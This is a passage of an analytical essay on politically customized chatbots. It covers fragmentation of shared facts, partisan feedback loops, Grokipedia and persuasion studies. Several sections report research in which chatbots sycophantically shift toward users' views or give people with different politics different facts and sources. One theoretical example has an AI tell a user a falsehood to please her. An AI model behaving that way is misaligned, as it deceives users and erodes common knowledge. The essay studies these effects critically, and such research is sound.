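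OpenAI also promises that when it removes content from an answer for legal reasons, it will tell consumers in that answer what kind of information is missing and why. If a country banned the promotion of gay rights, for example, users could at least see that the law had affected their answer. Such a notice is much less useful when further training has made a model consistently more favourable to a government, since no particular sentence is missing.

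The America.gov episode also shows why it is useful to give everyone the same answer. Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot of the chatbot saying that Biden had won the election, and others could then ask it about the election themselves. People noticed within a day that its answer had changed. If the chatbot had tailored its answers to each user, nobody could have told from two screenshots whether officials had changed it or it was responding to different users.

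Gârbacea replies to the general worry about accountability that developers can personalize within limits, and that shared systems already behave inconsistently. Both points are fair, although the second is also a reason not to add another source of inconsistency. Gârbacea responds less convincingly to the charge of manipulation, arguing that serving everyone a system built for the majority is also manipulation, through homogenization. A shared answer can mislead people, but critics can read it and object publicly, which they can't do with an answer only one person sees.

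Customization can also stop people from changing their minds. Dennis Petri, a scholar of religious freedom who shares some conservative views, turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. He explains in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* that he wants tools that help him find out when he is wrong, and doubts that any political tribe will build them. He also criticizes Gloo, a religious technology company, because its chatbot fits its spiritual answers to what the user already believes.

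### Counting the mismatches

Suppose community A has 70 people who oppose voter ID and 30 who favour it, and community B has 30 who oppose it and 70 who favour it. If everyone gets an answer that argues against voter ID, it won't match the views of 100 people, 30 in A and 70 in B. An answer in favour would also fail to match the views of 100 people. If each community gets its majority's answer, the total falls to 60, with 30 in each community. Tailoring the answer to each person reduces it to zero, if the model always correctly identifies which side the user is on.

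Tailoring and community defaults both divide the 200 people into two audiences of 100. With community defaults, each audience includes 30 people who disagree with the answer and have a reason to look for mistakes in it, whereas with perfect tailoring everyone already agrees with the answer they see. Tailoring also gives different answers to neighbours who disagree, so neither community has an answer that all its members can discuss.

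A balanced answer mismatches nobody if a mismatch means an answer that favours the other side, but it mismatches all 200 people if a mismatch means any answer that doesn't favour their own. Approval ratings avoid this ambiguity. In the PARETO study by Stray and colleagues, average approval was about 0.75 for an answer that argued the reader's side, 0.48 for one that argued the other side, and 0.69 for a balanced one. Applying each side's averages to the example gives these results.

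| Design | People mismatched | Average approval | Approval from the least satisfied people | Does everyone get the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partisan default | 100 | 0.61 | 0.47–0.48 | Yes |
| A partisan default for each community | 60 | 0.66 | 0.47–0.48 | Only within each community |
| Perfect individual tailoring | 0 | 0.75 | 0.74 | No |
| One balanced default | Depends on the definition | 0.69 | 0.68 | Yes |

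The balanced default does better than community defaults on average, and much better for the 60 people in local minorities. Community defaults would do better on average only if more than about 78% of each community were on one side, the threshold given earlier. No US state was that lopsided in the 2024 presidential election, when Trump's best result was about 72% in Wyoming. Some national majorities on single issues are larger, such as the 82% in Britain who support a mainly tax-funded health service. If British readers rated answers as PARETO's participants did, an answer that argued for tax funding would get slightly higher average approval there than a balanced one, but the other 18% would approve of it less.

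Perfect tailoring still scores 0.06 higher, but real models make mistakes. If a model guesses the user's side correctly 80% of the time, it mismatches 40 people and average approval falls to 0.69, about the same as the balanced default. Below about 78% accuracy it does worse than the balanced default, and below 70% it mismatches more people than community defaults do. A model could also guess a user's party correctly but misjudge their view of voter ID.

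The averages don't hold for every topic, abortion being one exception, and approval isn't the only thing that matters. But if a developer can write a good balanced answer, giving each community its own partisan default has little added benefit. People in different countries still need different answers about their own laws and institutions, which a developer can provide without siding with the local majority.

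### Limits on customization

Some users will want a one-sided answer anyway, and some governments will insist on their own versions. Developers can reduce the harm by keeping the facts the same in every version, making settings visible, showing the other side's answer, making it easy to leave, and not inferring anyone's politics without consent.

Keeping the facts the same for everyone is the least controversial limit on personalization, but it needs a precise definition. Gârbacea would hold factual accuracy constant, allow personalization on value-laden topics only with safeguards, and let models freely adapt style, tone and emphasis because these mainly affect the user. But emphasis doesn't belong with style and tone when the subject is political. One answer about voter ID could describe how rarely people impersonate other voters, and another could describe only convictions for election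 fraud. Every statement in both could be true, and readers would still come away with opposite ideas of the problem.

OpenAI's rule is better because it protects the balance of facts as well as their substance. A developer could make such a rule testable by listing the facts that every version of an answer must include. For voter ID, the list might include the estimate of 31 credible impersonation cases and the conflicting findings on turnout. A version for supporters could then include the argument that ID checks increase confidence in elections, but it couldn't leave out the evidence that impersonation is rare.

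Visible settings would let users know which viewpoint they are getting. Among other ideas, Hall proposes a marketplace where users choose a persona before they start. He notes that people might forget their choice or not know how to switch. A short label on each political answer, such as "conservative viewpoint, selected by you", would solve much of this problem. A slanted answer can still persuade people when it is labeled, but they will know that another version exists.

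Someone also has to decide which personas to offer. One reader of Hall's essay thought its app should include more choices, such as social democrats, Greens and old-school Republicans. Hall suggests that political groups could help write the personas that represent them, which would reduce the risk of caricature. It would also give those groups a direct way to influence chatbot users, so the requirement to include certain facts would have to apply to their personas too.

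The other side's answer could appear as a link or in a second column. Hall admits it is unclear how many people would follow an invitation to read more. A second column is harder to ignore, but it makes the answer longer, and the developer has to decide which two sides to show. If the second column is as full and fair as the first, the user in effect gets a balanced answer with their own side first.

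Being free to leave a default model helps most when people have another one to switch to. South Koreans who dislike the government's chatbot can keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI also plans to keep offering its global version in the UAE, but that version has to follow Emirati law, so switching to it won't restore content the law prohibits. Albergotti points out that people in countries with strict censorship may turn to open models that run on their own devices. This helps only those who know how to install one and suspect that they are missing something. Students have less freedom to switch if their school requires them to use an official version.

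The limit on inferring politics is the hardest to enforce. A developer can forbid its model to store a user's party, but as Gârbacea notes, models can infer political views from preferences that seem harmless, such as how a person likes to communicate. European Union data protection law already treats political opinions as a special category of data, which companies generally need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process. A user who lets a chatbot remember their job and favourite recipes has not thereby agreed to politically tailored answers. To obtain meaningful consent, the chatbot would have to tell users what it had inferred and how this would change their answers, so it might as well ask them which viewpoint they want.

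## Does customization split what people know in common?

Keeping the facts the same in every version of an answer takes work, and it will disappoint users who don't want to hear some of them. The main reason to do it is that people who get different answers may stop having facts and arguments in common. Researchers have found evidence for several steps by which this could happen, but nobody has shown that chatbots have already caused this in any society.

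### Fragmentation, disagreement and distrust

*Epistemic fragmentation* is the loss of shared facts, arguments and trusted sources between groups in one society. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues coined the term for a narrower problem in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. Everyone who reads the same printed newspaper sees the same advertisements, so a teacher can complain about one that exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies, even though it doesn't harm her. When advertisers target teenagers online, the teacher never sees the advertisement, so she can't complain about it.

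Milano and colleagues distinguish this from a *filter bubble*, in which a personalized system limits people's exposure to views unlike their own. Someone could see a wide range of advertisements and still not know what anyone else sees. Chatbots raise the same problem. Two users might both get balanced answers, but their conversations are private, so neither can check what the other read.

Fragmentation is easy to confuse with disagreement, polarization and distrust. What two neighbours know is fragmented if one has heard only about the 31 credible cases of voter impersonation that the law professor Justin Levitt found, the other has heard only about convictions for election fraud, and neither knows what the other has heard. If both know about the 31 cases, but one thinks they are too few to justify ID checks and the other wants the checks anyway, they disagree but have the fact in common.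 If they come to hold more extreme positions, or to dislike each other, that is polarization. If one of them suspects Levitt of making up the number, that is distrust. Some of the experts quoted in *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a study of how experts see AI disinformation, use "epistemic fragmentation" for people ceasing to believe in truth at all, which is closer to distrust.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025), a paper about how AI systems explain themselves, distinguishes two people's *common ground*, which is what both of them know, from their *common knowledge*, which is what both also know the other knows. If both neighbours' chatbots mention the 31 cases, but each neighbour assumes that the other's chatbot leaves them out, the neighbours have common ground without common knowledge. So if people suspect a chatbot of tailoring its answers, that suspicion could reduce common knowledge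 even if the answers never varied.

### What customization would have to do

Customization would split what people know in common only if chatbots gave people with different politics different facts or sources, not just a different tone. They would have to do this often and in a consistent direction, because chance differences would tend to even out. People would also have to believe what they read and lack other sources that fill the gaps.

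How much customization reduces what people know in common depends on whether they learn the omitted facts elsewhere. Suppose eight facts matter to the debate over voter ID. Each side's chatbot mentions the same four, plus two that the other side's chatbot leaves out. If each user has a 50% chance of learning any omitted fact from television, friends or a newspaper, the two users will on average have six of the eight facts in common. If the chance is only 10%, they will have 4.4. The same pair of chatbots can therefore do much more harm in a society where people rarely learn the omitted facts from other sources. Few American adults get news from chatbots, so most of what Americans know in common about the news still comes from other sources.

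### Do people with different politics get different facts?

*AI Pandering* (2026) found that chatbots gave simulated users different information depending on their politics. The study had language models play people with various political views and talk to ChatGPT and Grok for several turns about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots still moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different kinds of user and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was greatest for users with extreme views.

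This is hard to reconcile with the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of real accounts, in which ChatGPT's memory hardly changed its sources or tone. But the simulated users argued for their views over several turns, while the audit used single questions written by researchers. Chatbots may therefore tailor facts more for people who argue with them about politics than for people who look something up.

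Kelley and Riedl (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models the same prompts with and without an invented user's profile, which included details such as age, education and personality. A grading model then compared each pair of answers, so a result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

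When given a profile of the user, the models generally became more sympathetic and hedged more. Whether they also deferred to the user's views depended on the kind of conversation. When users asked for personal advice, the personalized answer accepted their view of the problem more readily than the unpersonalized one in only 27% of pairs, so knowing about the user made the models more willing to challenge them. On moral dilemmas, the figure was 51%. In debates, when the user said "I strongly disagree with your argument", the personalized answer was more open to the user's position in 73% of pairs.

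Kelley and Riedl also had one model defend a position against another for ten rounds. A profile of the challenger did not make the defender give up significantly more often, but objections based on the challenger's invented personal experiences did.

A question about politics can resemble either advice or debate. Someone who asks how tariffs will affect a small business wants advice, and personalization might get them a more independent answer, while someone who tells the chatbot it is wrong about tariffs has started a debate. But the experiment can't show that models divide users by party, because the profiles contained no politics. Personalization also didn't systematically make models more likely to give in on factual multiple-choice questions, and they seem to give in more easily on positions than on facts.

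### Can separate audiences pull models apart?

People could also end up with different facts because they use different models. Törnberg and colleagues describe a loop they call the centrifugal alignment spiral. Politically different users choose different models, each model learns from its own users' feedback, and the models become more different, which gives users more reason to choose the one that suits their politics.

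Their fine-tuning test concerns the middle of this loop. In that test, copies of a model gave different answers after training on feedback from mostly Democratic or mostly Republican raters. Because the test questions covered the same subjects as the training questions, the researchers repeated the test with a whole subject removed from training. The two Qwen copies had differed on 41% of the original questions. They still differed on 40% of those about the missing subjects, or 34% with another prompt format, and on average their differences still matched the raters' politics. The other two model families, Mistral and GPT-OSS, were less consistent. Mistral's political lean carried over reliably only to economic and welfare questions.

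The copies also differed more when more raters gave feedback. In a smaller version of Qwen, they differed on 20.6% of questions when 10 simulated raters judged each training question and on 32.9% when 50 did, with the same questions and the same rater politics.

The researchers then replaced some of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole population, which they call pooling.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
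|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The main test had no pair of copies trained on the same mix of feedback, but the last row helps make up for this. With full pooling, both copies learned from the same population, so 3.8% is a rough estimate of how far this model's copies diverge by chance. The raters' politics therefore probably caused most of the 31.9%. But the researchers ran each condition only once, on a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

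Pooling is easy for a company whose users come from both parties. It does much less if nearly all of them are on one side, because the company has little feedback from the other side to mix in. To fill that gap, competitors would have to share data or agree on a common reference set, and they have commercial reasons not to. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences count in the pool, which is the same problem as choosing among the midpoint, the median and the weighted mean.

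### How the simulated spiral works

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models for 100 rounds to see what happens when sorting and feedback continue together. Every user and model has a position from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The users form two equal groups centred on −0.4 and +0.4, and the models start close to 0.

In each round, every user chooses a model. A user at *x* gives a model at *z* the score −α|*x* − *z*|, and is more likely to choose a model with a higher score. The number α measures how much users care about political fit. Each model then moves according to this rule:

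*z*(next) = *z* + η(*f* − *z*) − λ*z*

Here *f* is the average feedback from the model's current users, η is how quickly the model follows them, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back toward the centre.

Suppose a model's audience is always 90% from the right-leaning group and 10% from the left-leaning one. Its average feedback is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. The model stops moving when the two pulls cancel out, so that η(*f* − *z*) = λ*z*, which gives a resting point of

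*z* = η*f* / (η + λ)

With the researchers' main values, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the model settles at 0.27. If the developer makes its pull five times as strong, with λ = 0.05, the model settles at 0.16. In both cases it stays more moderate than its audience. A developer can therefore limit the drift without knowing its users' politics, but it has to decide where the centre is.

In the full simulation the audience changes too. In a simplified case with two models, at +*z* and −*z*, and users at exactly −0.4 and +0.4, a small gap between the models grows if α is above 3 and shrinks if α is below 3. At α = 4, the gap at first grows by about 2% per round, and it stops growing when the models are near −0.26 and +0.26 and about 89% of each one's users come from its own side. At α = 2, the same small gap shrinks by about 2% per round and the models end up at the same position.

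The human model-choice experiment is compatible with both values of α. The main simulations set α to 4, near the top of the range the experiment supports, and produce a spiral. The wider set of simulations includes plausible cases with and without a spiral, so the simulations do not predict that the market will split.

The simulations do show that a split can happen without any company wanting one. Models that started slightly to the right of the others nearly always ended up even further to their right. Models hardly diverged when the feedback was shuffled so that they no longer learned from their own users, even though users still chose by political fit.

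Several steps in this argument remain untested. The simulated raters within each party all preferred the same answers, while real partisans often disagree. Commercial developers can also filter or balance their feedback. Nobody has checked whether users would notice the differences that partisan training produced, or switch models because of them. The simulated users also never change their minds, so the spiral is a theory of how models diverge and doesn't directly address what people know.

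Customization for individuals might even slow the spiral, since users have no political reason to leave a model whose answers match their own views. But the split would then occur inside one product, where outsiders would find it much harder to see.

### Two encyclopedias

Wikipedia already has an AI-written rival with a different slant. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, and presented it as a more neutral alternative. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four models, including Grok, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers then compared these ratings with experts' scores for the ideology of each politician's party.

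The models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 30%, mostly in the politician's favour. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral on average. Its articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, by 0.22 points for each standard deviation to the right, and less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. Wikipedia showed no significant economic lean but was slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality and immigration.

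The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87%, and the researchers did not check the ratings against human judgements. They took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia, but when they removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings did not change.

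The audit is limited evidence of fragmentation because it measured how favourable the articles were, not which facts they left out. Earlier research cited by Vlahos and colleagues describes Grokipedia as largely derived from Wikipedia, so the two probably share many facts. Grokipedia also has far fewer readers than Wikipedia, although chatbots have cited it, which could spread its slant to people who have never opened it. Anyone can still compare the two sites' articles.

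### What happened with social media

People had the same fear about social media, and the evidence is partly reassuring. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the amount of content from like-minded sources in the feeds of more than 23,000 American users by about a third for three months around the 2020 election. The users saw more varied content, but their political attitudes and belief in false claims did not change measurably. The experiment shows that people can see quite different content without their beliefs quickly diverging. It doesn't prove that separation is harmless, because a three-month change on one platform can't undo years of reading.

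Showing people the other side doesn't reliably fix this either. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) cites a Twitter experiment in which feeds from the opposing side increased engagement but did not improve people's self-reported understanding of that side. In another, recommending accounts with opposing views made users less willing to talk to someone from the other party.

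Chatbots could make fragmentation worse than social media does. A social media feed mostly selects posts that other people can also see and answer, but a chatbot writes a new response for one reader, so a misleading claim may never reach anyone who knows enough to object.

### What people learn from chatbots

Giving people different answers would matter much less if they still learned roughly the same things. Hall's *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which chatbots that fit people's politics left them less informed, but a large British study found no such loss.

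In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated the statements again. On the topics they researched, both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users finished about 6 to 10% faster.

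In a second trial with 1,711 people, those who used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support their existing beliefs learned as much as those who used the ordinary version. This suggests that accommodating people's beliefs does not necessarily destroy shared facts. Perhaps GPT-4o agreed with people's opinions while still getting the facts right, or perhaps people with a specific claim to check pay less attention to flattery. However, the sessions were short, and Luettgau and colleagues note that they did not test the most politically biased models. Participants also could not choose a chatbot that shared their politics, as most people did in the second experiment by He and colleagues.

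*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, the theoretical NBER paper, predicts that accommodation will do the most harm to people who are not in an echo chamber. In its model, political distortion is worst when a person's political preferences and factual beliefs diverge, and mildest when they match. For example, a woman might want the state to require voter ID but suspect that impersonation is rare. An AI designed to please her has a reason to tell her it is common. If she believes it, her side has one fewer person who could agree with the other side on that fact. The paper also finds that better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, so a gap could open between the informed and the uninformed as well as between the parties. These results are about an idealised AI, and nobody has yet tested them on real users.

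The size of any such effect in everyday use is uncertain. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a chatbot that argued against its users' opinions barely changed them. Users also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would limit the harm from a slant they disliked. But sycophantic chatbots validate people's opinions almost 50% more than other humans do, and users trust and prefer them, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a review of how chatbots influence their users. People would therefore have little reason to leave a chatbot whose slant they liked, even if it slowly narrowed what they knew.

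### Chatbots that bring people together

Some of the best evidence about AI and shared facts comes from experiments in which chatbots disagree with their users. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against the theory for three rounds. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

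Each person got a different conversation because the model responded to the evidence that person had given. This customization used different arguments to lead people toward the same facts. A single answer for everyone would have missed many of their reasons. However, the model had instructions to argue against the belief, and a model trained to please might not have done so.

Chatbots can also correct what people think about each other. Lira Luttges and colleagues ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans. In one, people estimated the other party's environmental attitudes and then talked for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of it. Before the conversation, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed buying green products, when in fact he or she mildly supported it. Afterwards, both parties' estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and people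 felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party on a scale of 0 to 100.

The chatbot somewhat exaggerated Republicans' views, scoring 3.1 for environmental attitudes where real Republicans averaged 3.7. It still helped because the Democrats' own estimates were even further off. The same chatbot could have made a better-informed audience's estimates worse.

The conversations affected behaviour too. In another of the studies, participants could talk to a real member of the other party or spend the same three minutes contemplating their own death. Of those who had first talked to a bot from the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had chatted with a bot about cats and dogs. In a study that followed Democrats for a week, though, most of the warmth had gone by the end. Hruschka and Appel (2026) found that people held less extreme views after a chatbot argued against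 their position, and felt warmer toward their opponents if it also accepted other views and asked questions.

All these chatbots told people things they didn't expect or want to hear, which accommodation training discourages. Participants had also agreed to take part, whereas someone outside an experiment who dislikes hearing from the other party can close the chat.

### The opposite risk

A single model for everyone would preserve a shared set of facts, but it could also push everyone's opinions in the same direction. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI-written summaries of history subtly shifted readers' opinions, even when the summaries were accurate and the questions neutral. In the experiments in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people moved toward a partisan model's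 position even when it contradicted their own politics, and noticing the bias did not prevent this.

This homogenizing effect is the strongest part of Gârbacea's case for personalization, although she accepts that personalization can create filter bubbles. Homogenization also makes mistakes harder to notice. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of political facts. If everybody uses it, everybody gets the same wrong answers, and no one sees a conflicting answer from another chatbot. If two groups use different models that are each wrong about 5%, and the mistakes are independent, both groups are wrong about the same fact only 0.25% of the time, but they get conflicting information about 9.5% of facts. Those conflicts are a form of fragmentation, but they also give people a reason to check.

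Getting different answers helps people catch mistakes only if they compare those answers, which private conversations discourage. The mistakes must also be independent, but models that learn from much the same text often make the same ones. Customized versions of one model could therefore repeat the same errors unnoticed while tailoring their emphasis to each user in ways nobody can compare.

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a much more extreme possibility, called atomisation, in which society breaks up into isolated pairs of one person and one AI, each pair with its own standards of evidence. This is conjecture, and researchers have measured nothing close to it.

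Researchers could still look for the early stages by giving the same factual quiz to people who use different models and settings, repeating it over several months, and asking participants what they think other people's chatbots say. The answers would measure both common ground and common knowledge. To find out what the chatbots actually told people, researchers would need volunteers to share their conversations. Milano and colleagues describe a similar project for social media, the Citizen Browser, which was meant to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that recorded what platforms showed them. Facebook moved to shut it down, citing privacy.
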